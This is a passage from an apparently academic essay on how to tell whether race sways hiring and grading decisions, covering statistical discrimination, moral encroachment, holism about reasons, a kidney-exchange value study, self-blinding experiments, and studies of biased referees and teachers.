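Mentioning race may have reminded participants which answer was respectable, but it also gave them information about the effects of the higher premium that they had no other way of getting. The experiment cannot separate these influences. Asking the hiring manager for a list avoids the first but also loses the second. A manager who had never wondered where black applicants live might list the district in good faith.

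### Race as an end, as evidence and as a correction

"Race should not matter" is also ambiguous, because race can matter in different ways. Economists distinguish two of them. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described employers who would give up money to avoid employing members of some group. This is taste-based discrimination, and race matters to these employers as an end. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described employers who have no such taste but cannot observe ability directly, so they use race as evidence. This is statistical discrimination. In a simple version, the employer estimates ability as an average of the applicant's own score and the score typical of the applicant's group:

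estimated ability = r × (test score) + (1 − r) × (group average)

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one, and is the same for both groups. Suppose that r is 0.8, that white applicants average 70 and black applicants 65, and that one applicant from each group scores 80. The estimates are 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78 for the white applicant and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 77 for the black applicant. The black applicant's estimate is one point lower because of race, even though the employer has no preference for either race.

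Better information reduces this kind of discrimination. If r rises to 0.95, the gap shrinks from a point to a quarter of a point. But an employer with a taste for white colleagues would have no reason to change the deduction with better information. If an employer relies on group averages that are wrong, that employer has a false belief, which is a bias in Armstrong's narrow sense.

Race can also matter as a correction. Suppose the manager relies on reference letters whose writers understate black applicants' ability by 3 points. If a white applicant and a black applicant both have an ability of 80, their letters will suggest 80 and 77 respectively. A manager who wants ratings to match ability has to add 3 points to the black applicant's letter score. The rule "race should not matter" forbids this correction, even though "only ability should matter" requires it.

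In this example, the weight of race depends on what one holds fixed.

| | Weight of race among applicants with the same letters | Weight of race among applicants with the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| The manager takes the letters at face value | 0 | −3 |
| The manager adds 3 points for black applicants | +3 | 0 |

Researchers who sent out identical files would conclude that the first manager is neutral and the second favours black applicants. That would be correct about how the managers treat identical files, but wrong about how they treat equally able applicants.

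The example assumes that the manager knows the size of the error. In practice, 3 points would be an average, and adding it would overrate black applicants whose referees had been fair. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race. A manager could sometimes avoid the problem by finding a better measure of ability than the letters, which would satisfy both people who want race ignored and people who want only ability to count.

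Asking which factors alone should matter also gets different answers, depending on whether the manager lists the measurements in the file or the quality they are supposed to measure.

| What the manager says | Deducting points for the district | Using group averages | Adding 3 points to correct the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race should not matter | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Only test scores and experience should matter | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out, along with the letters |
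| Only ability should matter | Allowed if living there predicts ability | Allowed if the averages are accurate | Required |

The answer "only ability should matter" still allows race as evidence of ability, even though it sounds like the strictest answer. Using group averages and correcting the letters are mathematically the same kind of step, since both use race to improve an estimate of ability. Many people would reasonably accept the correction but reject the group average. The average lowers an applicant's rating because of how other people scored, while the correction undoes a mistake about this applicant. With either question, the questioner can't tell that someone holds this view without also asking about each use of race.

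### Must fairness cost accuracy?

If group averages do improve the estimates, ignoring them seems to make a manager fairer but less accurate. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that people in a society structured by race cannot avoid such conflicts. Basu's *The Specter of Normative Conflict* retells Gendler's main example, which comes from the autobiography of the black historian John Hope Franklin. At a Washington club where all the staff but few of the members are black, a member looking for someone to fetch her coat sees Franklin, who is well dressed, and assumes he works there. On Gendler's view, the member must either ignore information about the racial makeup of the staff and members or treat Franklin unfairly by using it.

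Basu denies that the member has to choose between being rational and being fair, because how much evidence a belief needs depends on what is at stake. Suppose a woman thinks the bank is open on Saturday. Her evidence is enough if her spouse can deposit a cheque at any time, but the same evidence is not enough if a late deposit means a penalty. Basu argues that moral stakes have a similar effect, a view known as moral encroachment. Mistaking a guest for a servant because of his race wrongs him, so the proportion of black staff is not enough to justify the belief, and the member who withholds judgment is being rational as well as fair.

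One objection is that people would then need more evidence for beliefs about black people than for beliefs about white people, which seems unfair in itself. Basu replies that moral considerations can also reduce the evidence a belief needs. If people routinely discount what women say, for example, they may have a duty to believe women on less evidence. This is close to correcting the reference letters. Basu accepts that it is hard to say when moral considerations should raise the standard of evidence and when they should lower it, and that people could manipulate such flexible standards.

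Moral encroachment also fits yes-or-no beliefs better than ratings. The employer who rates the black applicant 77 and the white applicant 78 need not believe either is the better candidate, so a rule about when to believe something does not determine whether the employer may keep the one-point difference.

Madva replies to Gendler differently, arguing that knowledge of stereotypes is useful, for example in recognising that an employer has relied on one. Stereotypes do harm when they come to mind too easily and at the wrong moments, and people can change how easily this happens without forgetting anything. In one computer task, participants see pictures of people holding a gun or a phone and must quickly decide whether to "shoot". Many are more likely to shoot unarmed black people than unarmed white people. Mendoza and colleagues (2010) reduced this bias by having participants rehearse the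 plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!"

That plan names the one feature that should matter and does not mention race. Trying to suppress a thought can make it come back more strongly, so telling people what to attend to may be more practical than telling them what to ignore. But a plan that mentions race can work too. Madva cites a study by Stewart and Payne (2008) in which people who planned to think "safe" when they saw a black face showed less implicit bias.

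This reply works best when race is irrelevant to the task, as it is when somebody is holding a gun. It is less convincing for an employer whose group averages are accurate. Madva answers that in such cases people may need to reconsider their aim, as the participants who wanted equal premiums may have done. A manager who listed "predicted performance" as the only relevant factor might decide the list was wrong after seeing that it allows group averages to count.

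### Can one list be right for every case?

Both questions assume that a feature either should matter or should not. Some philosophers doubt this because a feature can matter in one case and not in another.

The doubt arose partly from a common way of arguing in ethics. James Rachels wanted to show that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die, so he compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem to act equally badly, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejected this inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, the inference relies on the assumption that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every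 pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would be true if each factor added a fixed amount to a total, but factors may combine in other ways.

Experiments with matched résumés have the same structure. Suppose a manager deducts a point from black applicants with less than five years' experience and from no one else. Two applicants with six years' experience who differ only in race would get the same rating, and a researcher who tested only that pair would wrongly conclude that race has no weight. Whether someone wants a factor to count can also depend on other facts. For example, someone may think that a conviction for theft should count against a cashier but not against a gardener. Answering "yes" or "no" to whether convictions should matter would misstate that person's view about one of the jobs, as would a single list of the factors that should matter for both.

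Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, replies that only a naive kind of addition is at fault. Brown's example is a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Naive addition says that the value of being virtuous and happy is the value of being virtuous plus the value of being happy. Happiness would then have to add the same amount for everyone. Naive addition is also absurd, since "happy and happy" just means "happy", so the value of being happy would have to equal twice itself, and only zero does. Brown's replacement avoids counting anything twice:

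v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

This version is compatible with the Kantian view. Suppose that being virtuous and happy is worth 6, virtuous and unhappy 2, vicious and unhappy 0, and vicious and happy −2. One can get all four values by adding up these parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −4 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
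| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

The last three parts are true of a virtuous and happy person, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other three combinations work the same way. Additivity still holds, but only because the parts are no longer ordinary features. If you asked people what should matter in hiring, nobody would list "not both a convicted thief and a cashier". A manager who gives convictions the same weight for every job is still adding naively.

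Jonathan Dancy makes a more general claim, called holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates it with the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. A receptive audience enables the humour to count, a gloomy mood can intensify the reason, and offensiveness can defeat it altogether. Holism would explain why race is normally irrelevant to hiring but relevant to casting an actor as Martin Luther King. In the example of the reference letters, the referees' unfairness enables race to count.

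Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz respond that the full reason includes its context. The full reason against hiring the cashier is "a conviction for theft, in a job that involves handling cash", and this counts the same way wherever it occurs. A list of full reasons could therefore stay fixed, but the reasons may become so detailed that the same one rarely comes up twice.

Other critics accept holism but deny that it rules out lists, because the conditions under which a feature counts may follow a pattern that people can write down. Dancy answers that a principle which happened to fit such a pattern would be a "cosmic accident". Selim Berker objects to Dancy's position because, if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes hard to explain what it means for any one reason to count in favour of something.

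For hiring, it may be enough to treat a list of relevant factors as a set of defaults. Race does not count unless someone can show why it counts in a particular case, such as because of distorted recommendation letters. Dancy similarly suggested that pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't.

Even if holism is true, it could be a poor guide for a biased person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as at best crutches that "a morally sensitive person would not require", but the hiring manager, who marks black applicants down without noticing, is not such a person. Deciding afresh in each case whether a feature counts gives the manager more opportunities to let race affect the decision, so a rigid list of relevant features could produce better decisions even if it is sometimes wrong.

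### A list for allocating kidneys

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number, so the algorithm needs a way to break the tie. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked the public first which features should count in breaking ties, and then how much.

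First, 100 people recruited online each named four attributes of patients that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Attribute | People who said it ought to count | People who said it ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
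| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three factors and used them to describe eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should get a kidney. The young light drinker without cancer was chosen in 94.0 percent of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 percent.

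The researchers gave each patient a score p, chosen so that the scores predicted these choices as well as possible:

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young light drinker without cancer had a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer had a score of 0.236. The formula predicts that people would choose the patient without cancer 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 81 percent of the time.

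In simulations of five years of matching, the usual algorithm found a match for about 62 percent of patients of every type. When the scores broke ties, patients of the most favoured type were nearly twice as likely to get a match as those of the least favoured. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones that kept the patients in the same order led to almost the same matches.

These choices show little sign of holism. Patients who had had skin cancer won a share of their comparisons that was 17 to 20 percentage points lower, whatever their age and drinking. But these figures are averages across 289 people and cover only three features. Some individuals may have cared about cancer only in patients who did not drink.

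One weakness of the open question was that people could list only what came to mind. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 of the 100 might have said yes if asked directly whether a criminal record should count, though only 9 thought of it. The researchers had also given age as an example, which probably inflated its total. They also partly decided the final list themselves. More than three times as many people said dependents should count as said they should not, but dependents did not make the top three, so nobody in the second stage could favour a patient with small children.

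Most participants did not find race an acceptable basis for priority, and the patient descriptions left it out, so nobody's choices could depend directly on it. Freedman and colleagues say this reduces but doesn't remove the problem of biases that people themselves reject, since subtler ones can remain. For instance, describing a patient as a heavy drinker may make some people picture a particular kind of person.

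### Lists that people adjust to fit a favourite

A manager can also favour white applicants while following a list, by changing how much each item counts. Suppose the list contains only education and experience. One applicant scores 9 out of 10 for education and 5 for experience, and another scores 5 and 9. If the manager gives education 60 percent of the weight, the first applicant wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the manager gives experience 60 percent, the second wins by the same margin. A manager who chooses the weights after reading the files can hire either applicant and truthfully say that nothing else counted.

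People seem to shift their criteria, as Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did when they favoured a man for police chief. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit to the importance of each criterion before they learned the candidates' sex. This suggests that shifting the criteria helped cause the discrimination and was not only an excuse made up afterwards.

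The timing of the manager's list is therefore as important as its content. If the manager says after a decision that only experience should matter, that explanation may be a product of the bias it seems to rule out. A list made before the decision is better evidence of the manager's values, especially if it includes weights. It can still be biased if the manager already knows which group tends to have which qualification. For example, a manager who knows that few black applicants attended an elite school might give that school extra weight.

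### Do people know which weights they use?

Someone who says that only experience and test scores should count may also believe that only these do. Researchers can test this belief through policy capturing. A participant rates many files whose features vary, and a regression (a statistical method for separating the effects of several features) estimates the weight of each feature. Researchers can then compare these estimates with the weights the participant reports.

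The estimates are harder to interpret when features are correlated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues that many common indices of importance disagree when this happens, and recommends using the expected change in the rating when one feature changes by one unit. In the district example, a regression that included only race would estimate a 2-point penalty for being black. Adding the district would change the estimated penalties to 0 for race and 4 points for the district. If every black applicant and no white applicant lived in the district, no regression could separate the effects of the two features.

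Evidence on how well people know how much weight they give each feature is mixed. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor features and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. In *Subjective versus statistical importance weights*, John and Edwards (1978) taught 17 people a rule for valuing diamonds through feedback over 100 trials, then had them estimate the importance of each feature. They took the results as strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking. But these participants had just learned the rule in a laboratory, while a manager's habits may have formed over decades without anyone pointing them out.

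People can know how they make decisions even when the weights they report don't match the estimated ones, because some people don't weigh every factor. For example, a manager might reject anyone with a test score below 60 and then hire whoever has the most experience. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* accounts for this by asking participants for both their method and their weights, and comparing the answers with models of their actual choices.

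Participants in the diamond experiment also had no reason to be ashamed of any weight, whereas the manager has every reason not to notice a half-point deduction for race. Accurate reports about diamonds therefore do not show that reports about race would be accurate. However, researchers can test a list, because it implies that every feature left off it has a weight of zero. If the names on otherwise identical files still predict the manager's ratings, race affects the manager's decisions even though it is not on the list.

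### Which question to ask

Asking about race alone is most useful once there is evidence that race has an effect. The manager can then say whether that half point should be there, which is more informative than agreeing with a principle that almost everyone accepts. It is also the right question for someone who wants to exclude race from their decisions whatever else turns out to be relevant, even if race carried accurate information.

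Asking for a complete list of factors is more useful before a decision, when nobody knows which features will affect it. The questioner should also ask for weights before the manager sees any files or anyone mentions race. The manager should also say whether the list names the qualities that matter or only the measurements to use.

The ratings will then show which unlisted features have an effect, and the manager can consider those one at a time. The list would reveal the deduction for the district, which a question about race would not. If asked why each unlisted feature had an effect, a manager who had added 3 points to black applicants' letter scores could explain that the points were meant to undo the referees' mistake.

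## What do people do when they can hide a feature, or learn that it swayed them?

Asking the hiring manager about race only works if the manager can and will answer. Researchers can instead watch what people do with information. In some experiments, people choose whether to see a feature before they make a decision. In others, researchers tell people that they may be biased and then check whether their decisions change.

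### Offering the feature for sale

Armstrong's test for prejudice looks at what information people choose to get. Suppose the pilot who flies faster when Wagner is playing hasn't noticed doing so. While the pilot is planning a flight, an AI offers to reveal the music programme, perhaps for a small price. Someone who wanted to fly faster to Wagner would have a reason to buy the programme, because the flight plan would depend on it. This pilot sees no connection between the music and the plan, and so has no reason to pay. The AI can then point out the pattern and ask whether the pilot agrees with it.

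This reasoning relies on the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing:

value of information = expected value of the best choice with the information − expected value of the best choice without it

If nothing the person could learn would change the choice, the value is zero.

Suppose the hiring manager must choose between two applicants whose qualifications score 7.0 and 6.8. The files are anonymous, each applicant is equally likely to be black or white, and the manager can pay to see photographs. If the manager wants black applicants to lose half a point, the photographs change the decision in one case out of four, when the stronger applicant is black and the weaker one is white. The manager then values the stronger applicant at 6.5 and the weaker one at 6.8, so choosing the weaker one gains 0.3 points. Averaged over all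 four cases, the photographs are worth 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 points to this manager.

A manager who wants only qualifications to count expects to gain nothing from the photographs. But if this manager has an unnoticed bias of half a point, the photographs lead the manager, in that same case out of four, to hire the applicant who scored 6.8 instead of the one who scored 7.0. That is an average loss of 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 points.

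| Manager | What the photographs seem to be worth | What they are really worth |
|---|---|---|
| Wants race to count | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Wants race ignored and can ignore it | 0 | 0 |
| Wants race ignored but has an unnoticed bias | 0 | −0.05 |
| Wants race ignored and knows about the bias | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The manager who knows about the bias should pay to keep the photographs hidden. Psychologists use the term self-blinding for choosing not to see a feature so that it cannot affect one's judgment. Conventional economic models do not allow for this. As Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) explain in *Measuring information preferences*, these models assume that people can always ignore information that is no use to them.

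Even if everyone calculated like this, buying the photographs would not prove that a manager wants race to count for its own sake. The manager might want to use race as evidence of ability, or to correct for reference letters that understate ability. Photographs also show age and looks. The offer must come before a decision that the manager cannot revise, just as a pilot needs a programme only if the pilot cannot speed up when the music starts.

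### How often people choose to look

For the dissertation *Exploring Preferences for ‘Blinding’ One’s Own Judgment*, Fath (2020) had 273 people in a university laboratory grade someone's brainstormed list of uses for a brick. The graders believed their grades would help decide who won a cash prize. Before grading, they could look at a profile with the person's name and photograph, and 46 percent of those who simply had to choose did so. Others first had to say whether they thought they should see the profile. Only 18.4 percent said yes, but 39 percent then looked, so at least a fifth of this group looked at the profile after saying they should not see it.

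People who looked at the photograph, which showed an obese man, gave an average grade of 46 out of 100, compared with 55 from those who did not look. Another of Fath's experiments makes it less likely that those who looked were harsher graders anyway. In it, 804 people watched a video of someone doing a pattern-recognition task and estimated how often the person was right, which was 69 percent of the time. A profile mentioned that the person had scored only 40 percent on a maths task. Some participants chose whether to see the profile, while the experimenter decided at random for others.

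| | Average estimate after seeing the profile | Average estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Experimenter chose at random | 64.9% | 69.9% |

The profile lowered estimates by about as much when people could not choose whether to see it as when they could, so the effect did not come from differences between people who chose to look and people who didn't.

In a third experiment, with 459 people, Fath found a larger gap between what people do and what they say they should do. Of those who could see a profile, 45 percent chose to, while 32.5 percent of those who only imagined the situation said they would. When others were asked what they should do to make an unbiased judgment, 9.7 percent said they should look. But that question gave people a goal they might not have had. Someone who cared more about satisfying their curiosity than about being unbiased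 could answer "no" and then look without contradicting themselves. The brick experiment is better evidence of a real conflict because people were asked only whether they should look, and the same people then chose whether to.

Asking people whether they should see information that could bias them can make them less likely to look at it. Fath asked 803 people with managerial experience to rate an applicant for a job in social media. Some were just given the choice of seeing the applicant's name and photograph, and 37.6 percent of them asked to. The rest first said whether they should see them in order to be unbiased. In that group, 15.1 percent said they should, and 21.5 percent then asked to see them. In six further experiments, the same prompt roughly halved the share of people who looked. The question may have helped people act on a view they already held. It may also have made looking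 awkward for people who had just said they shouldn't. Fath expected the prompt to work through this pressure to be consistent, which makes the 21.5 percent a doubtful measure of what people want when nobody has prompted them.

Another prompt asked people whether seeing a profile would make their estimate more or less accurate, without mentioning bias or what they should do. In an experiment with 1,207 people, it reduced the share who looked from 54.5 to 45.1 percent. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Of the people who answered the question, 26.5 percent thought the profile would help, and 83.8 percent of these looked. Among the rest, who thought it would do harm or have no effect, 31.2 percent looked. So about 22 in every 100 people looked while thinking it would help, and about 23 looked without thinking so. Only the first group behaved as the value of information predicts.

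### Why curiosity spoils the simple test

Many of the others were probably just curious. In the experiment with 459 people, those who chose to look gave curiosity an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 as a motive, and those who declined gave it 1.9. People gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been explaining a choice they had made for other reasons. Changing when people can see the information gives better evidence.

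Most of the people in Fath's study who wanted to see an applicant's photograph did not want it for the decision. The study asked 1,199 people to judge how well an applicant suited a social media job. One group could see the applicant's name and photograph before rating the applicant or not at all, and 43.6 percent asked to see them. A second group could also choose to see them after a first rating, and only 21.3 percent wanted them beforehand. A third group rated the applicant without being told that a photograph was available. When Fath then offered it, 71.5 percent looked, but only 19.1 percent changed their ratings.

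By Armstrong's test, all of these people would seem to want the applicant's appearance to count. A small penalty might not deter them. In an experiment by Hsee and Ruan (2016), some of the pens in front of participants gave an electric shock when clicked, and people clicked more pens when they could not tell which ones would shock them, risking pain to learn something of no use to them.

In *Blinding curiosity*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022) reported further support for the role of curiosity from seven studies with 4,356 participants and replications with another 9,570. In a later review, *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance*, Fath, Zhang and Larrick (2025) distinguish curiosity from mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is, and argue that each calls for a different remedy. The distinction also matters for inferring values, because someone who looks out of curiosity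 wants to know the applicant's race but doesn't necessarily want it to count. Someone who wrongly thinks a photograph reveals ability has a bias in Armstrong's narrow sense, and correcting the belief should remove the wish to look.

A better test would compare what the manager would pay to see the photographs before choosing an applicant with what the manager would pay once the choice is final. If the answers are £5 and £4, about £1 is for using the photographs and £4 is for satisfying curiosity. This assumes that the manager is equally curious both times. *The demand for and avoidance of information*, which reports five experiments with 2,361 people, found that people want information more when they have only recently realised they lack it. Researchers should therefore mention the photographs well before making either offer.

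Promising to show the photographs later also reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a follow-up with about 100 people, Fath guaranteed that everyone would see the name and photograph after judging the applicant, and about a quarter still asked to see them first. Of these, 59 percent said they thought seeing them would help them decide, and 44 percent said they were curious (they could give more than one reason).

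A computer could also offer to adjust the manager's ratings for race without revealing anyone's race. Since this would not satisfy any curiosity about race, a manager who accepted would presumably want race to count in some way. Asking which way the ratings should be adjusted, and why, would then help to distinguish a preference for white colleagues from an attempt to correct for unfair reference letters.

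### Why refusing to look is hard to interpret

People may also turn down information for reasons other than not wanting it to count. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of seven kinds of information about job applicants. The list included either the applicant's race and gender or a name and picture. Each participant ticked either what they wanted to see or what they wanted to leave out, and chose either for themselves or for another person who would do the screening.

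| Information | For oneself, shown unless ticked | For oneself, hidden unless ticked | For someone else, shown unless ticked | For someone else, hidden unless ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17.6% | 19.0% | 14.7% | 5.0% |
| Gender | 30.4% | 18.0% | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Picture | 33.6% | 26.0% | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| Name | 66.4% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 35.2% |

The figures are the percentages of participants who chose to see each item or show it to the other person. About nine in ten chose clearly relevant information, such as work experience, whichever way the list worked.

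When participants had to tick the information they wanted to see for themselves, 19 percent asked for race and 50 percent asked for the name. In a separate survey, 104 people with hiring experience rated names as less biasing than race. But names often reveal race, so a manager who turned down "race" and accepted the name could still mark black applicants down. Turning down race would be some evidence that the manager doesn't want it to count, and accepting the name would be little evidence that they do.

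A manager who reads the names on ordinary job applications reveals even less, because the names are there by default. Fath surveyed 828 human resources professionals, and 81 percent had never worked for an organisation that hid such information during hiring.

Participants chose the potentially biasing items 32.9 percent of the time for themselves and 21.4 percent for others. Fath and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to think others are more prone to bias than they are themselves. If so, the rule a manager would set for someone else may be a better guide to which features the manager thinks should count than the rule they would set for themselves, since it depends less on their confidence in their own objectivity. But people might also keep information from others because they trust their own judgment more in general.

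A manager who secretly wants white colleagues might decline to see applicants' race in order to make a good impression. Fath and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing people who have to answer for their choices with people who don't. They also point out that some participants may have wanted to see race in order to help disadvantaged applicants, so asking to see it doesn't necessarily indicate hostility.

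### Using information on purpose

Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally "Biased"* that many people who fail to ignore information don't want to ignore it, although psychologists have often assumed that they can't. They began with the classic hindsight bias experiment, in which people who have learned the correct answer to a multiple-choice question overestimate how many others would choose it. When they asked participants whether using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, about 70 percent said yes. These participants may not have been trying to ignore the answer, though researchers had treated the overestimates as a failure to do so.

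In the next experiment, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people whether they would use the correct answer, if they had it, to predict how another person would respond. The researchers then randomly chose who would learn the answer. Learning it produced hindsight bias only in the people who had said they would use it, so an observer who treated the bias as an unwanted influence would have been wrong about everyone who showed it.

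They also ran a mock trial with 571 participants. A man was accused of murdering his ex-wife and her neighbour, and the evidence was weak except for a phone call in which he confessed. Earlier research had found that mock jurors largely disregard such a call if the judge says the recording is unreliable, but not if the police intercepted it without a warrant. Jurors seem to have wanted to use evidence they thought was true. When the judge explained the consequences of allowing searches without warrants, fewer voted guilty. According to Chicago Booth's *You Can’t Ignore What You Already Know*, the more detailed the explanation was, the more likely jurors were to disregard the evidence.

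This is the strongest evidence against treating every influence that people "should" ignore as one they don't want. The half point in the manager's ratings could come from a belief that race predicts performance, and the manager might be using race deliberately. Even so, the manager would want race to count only as evidence. The jurors stopped relying on the confession once they had a good enough reason, and the manager might likewise stop relying on race after learning that the belief was false or that using it was unfair.

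People know when they have been given the correct answer to a quiz question or have heard a recorded confession, and they can ask themselves what they would have thought without it. But when racial bias makes an applicant's experience look slightly thin, the manager has no separate piece of information to set aside.

Fath tested whether people could ignore information they had chosen not to see. In a mock hiring task, 203 people chose whether to see an applicant's name and photograph, but everyone was eventually shown both. The photograph showed a man who looked to be either in his thirties or in his sixties, and the rest of the résumé was the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had asked for the photograph rated the younger man 4.95 and the older man 3.97. Those who had declined it rated them 4.79 and 3.77, so the younger man's advantage was about one point in both groups.

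Nobody told participants to ignore the photograph, so this is less direct evidence against Dietvorst and Simonsohn than it seems. Those who had declined to see it read an apology saying the researchers needed more people to judge the applicant after seeing the résumé, and some may have taken this as an instruction to use everything on the page. As Fath notes, the short list of credentials might also have seemed odd for a man in his sixties. A better experiment would ask managers whether they would use applicants' photographs, then show the photographs to a random half of them and tell them to ignore race. If race still affected the ratings of managers who had said they would not use the photographs, the effect would probably be unwanted, although some of them might have lied.

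### Basketball referees who read about their bias

People sometimes change their behaviour after finding out about a bias. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007) examined foul calls in the National Basketball Association (NBA). The league assigns its three-person refereeing crews to games more or less arbitrarily, so the same players meet crews of different racial make-up. Crews called up to about 4 percent fewer fouls against players when the crew's race matched the players' own. The referees had good reason to be accurate. The league's commissioner claimed that no other employees in the world were ranked, reviewed and analysed so closely.

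The study received wide press coverage in May 2007. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2013), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, examined games played after the original sample and found that the bias continued until the coverage and then disappeared. In an earlier account of the same research, they reported that it was absent over the following four years. Since the bias had persisted for years under close monitoring, it seems unlikely to have faded by coincidence just as the story came out. But there was no comparison group of referees who had not heard the news, so other changes around the same time could have contributed.

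The researchers became more cautious about what had caused the change. In 2013 they thought the most likely explanation was that individual referees had changed how they made decisions once they were aware of their biases. The published version, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), lists this as one possible explanation, alongside pressure from the league and adjustments by the players. It describes the result as a new kind of Hawthorne effect, a change in people's behaviour because they know they are being observed.

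If referees changed because they disliked what they had learned, the bias was a prejudice in Armstrong's sense. If they changed because they feared for their jobs, some may still have wanted to favour players of their own race. Players could also have removed the gap by changing how they played in front of different crews, and then the result would not be evidence about the referees' values. The data cover the referees only as a group, and only in games that everyone could watch, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

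### Teachers who saw their own test scores

In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) used randomised experiments to study grading in Italian schools. Teachers gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils of similar ability, as measured by anonymously marked standardised tests. The researchers also gave teachers an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on immigrants.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomised whether teachers learned their IAT scores before or after assigning end-of-term grades. The grade gap between native and immigrant pupils was smaller among teachers who learned their scores first. Because the timing was random, outside events are a much less likely explanation here than for the referees.

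The second experiment compared showing teachers their own scores with giving them more general material on avoiding bias. The average effects were similar, but teachers with stronger negative stereotypes responded only to their own scores. People who think the problem lies with others may find general advice easy to dismiss.

*Revealing implicit stereotypes*, VoxEU's summary of the early results, reports that the teachers who changed after learning of their stereotypes were those who did not express views against immigrants, such as those who agreed that immigrants and natives should have the same right to jobs. Teachers who openly held negative views did not change. We would expect this if the first group rejected the stereotype as a prejudice once they learned of it, and the second group already accepted it. The finding does not prove this, since teachers who give egalitarian answers on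 a survey may also be the ones who worry most about looking biased.

The scores also measured teachers' associations rather than bias in their grading. In the 2018 version of the study, maths teachers with stronger stereotypes gave immigrants lower grades, but literature teachers with stronger stereotypes did not. Yet literature teachers who learned their scores before grading also gave immigrants higher grades. Some may have been correcting for a bias that had never affected their grades, and the researchers warn that revealing scores could lead such teachers to favour immigrants.

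### What a change in behaviour reveals

An average can improve without anyone correcting a bias. Suppose one teacher marks immigrants down by half a point and another treats everyone equally, so the average penalty is a quarter of a point. Both then learn their IAT scores. The biased teacher ignores the result, but the fair teacher worries about it and starts adding half a point to immigrants' grades. The average gap is now zero, although the first teacher is as biased as before and the second now favors immigrants. Researchers therefore need to measure each teacher's grading before and after they learn their score.

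Suppose the hiring manager learns about the half point, and the gap then changes in the next batch of ratings. The manager may reject the bias, be afraid of getting caught, or have overcorrected. A comparison between ratings that the employer will check and ratings that nobody can trace to the manager would help distinguish these explanations. The table shows the rating gap between equally qualified black and white applicants. A negative number means that black applicants get lower ratings.

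| | Ratings the employer checks | Untraceable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the manager learns of the bias | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rejects the bias and corrects it accurately | 0 | 0 |
| Fears exposure | 0 | −0.5 |
| Corrects by too much | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Someone can reject a bias and still overcorrect for it. A manager who learns only that they are "biased" has to guess how much to add to black applicants' ratings, as the teachers did. If the manager learned that the gap was half a point and still added 0.8, the extra 0.3 would be harder to explain as a bad guess. It might instead reflect a wish to make up for past ratings or to favour black applicants.

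If a gap returns when ratings can't be traced, that does not prove the manager wanted it all along. Compensating for a bias takes effort, and people who would prefer to be fair may still try less hard when nobody is checking. The manager may also be unable to correct the bias.

Researchers could make fairness easier by offering to hide the names on future applications. If a manager accepted in private, and gave up a little time or money to do so, that would be good evidence that the manager wants race not to count. Refusing would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because the manager might just be curious about who the applicants are.

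## What if a person does want race to count?

Suppose the hiring manager sees the figures, agrees that race lowers black applicants' ratings by half a point, and says that it should. The manager has thought about it, is not ashamed of it, and would give the same ratings if nobody could trace them. Armstrong would count this half point as a preference rather than a prejudice.

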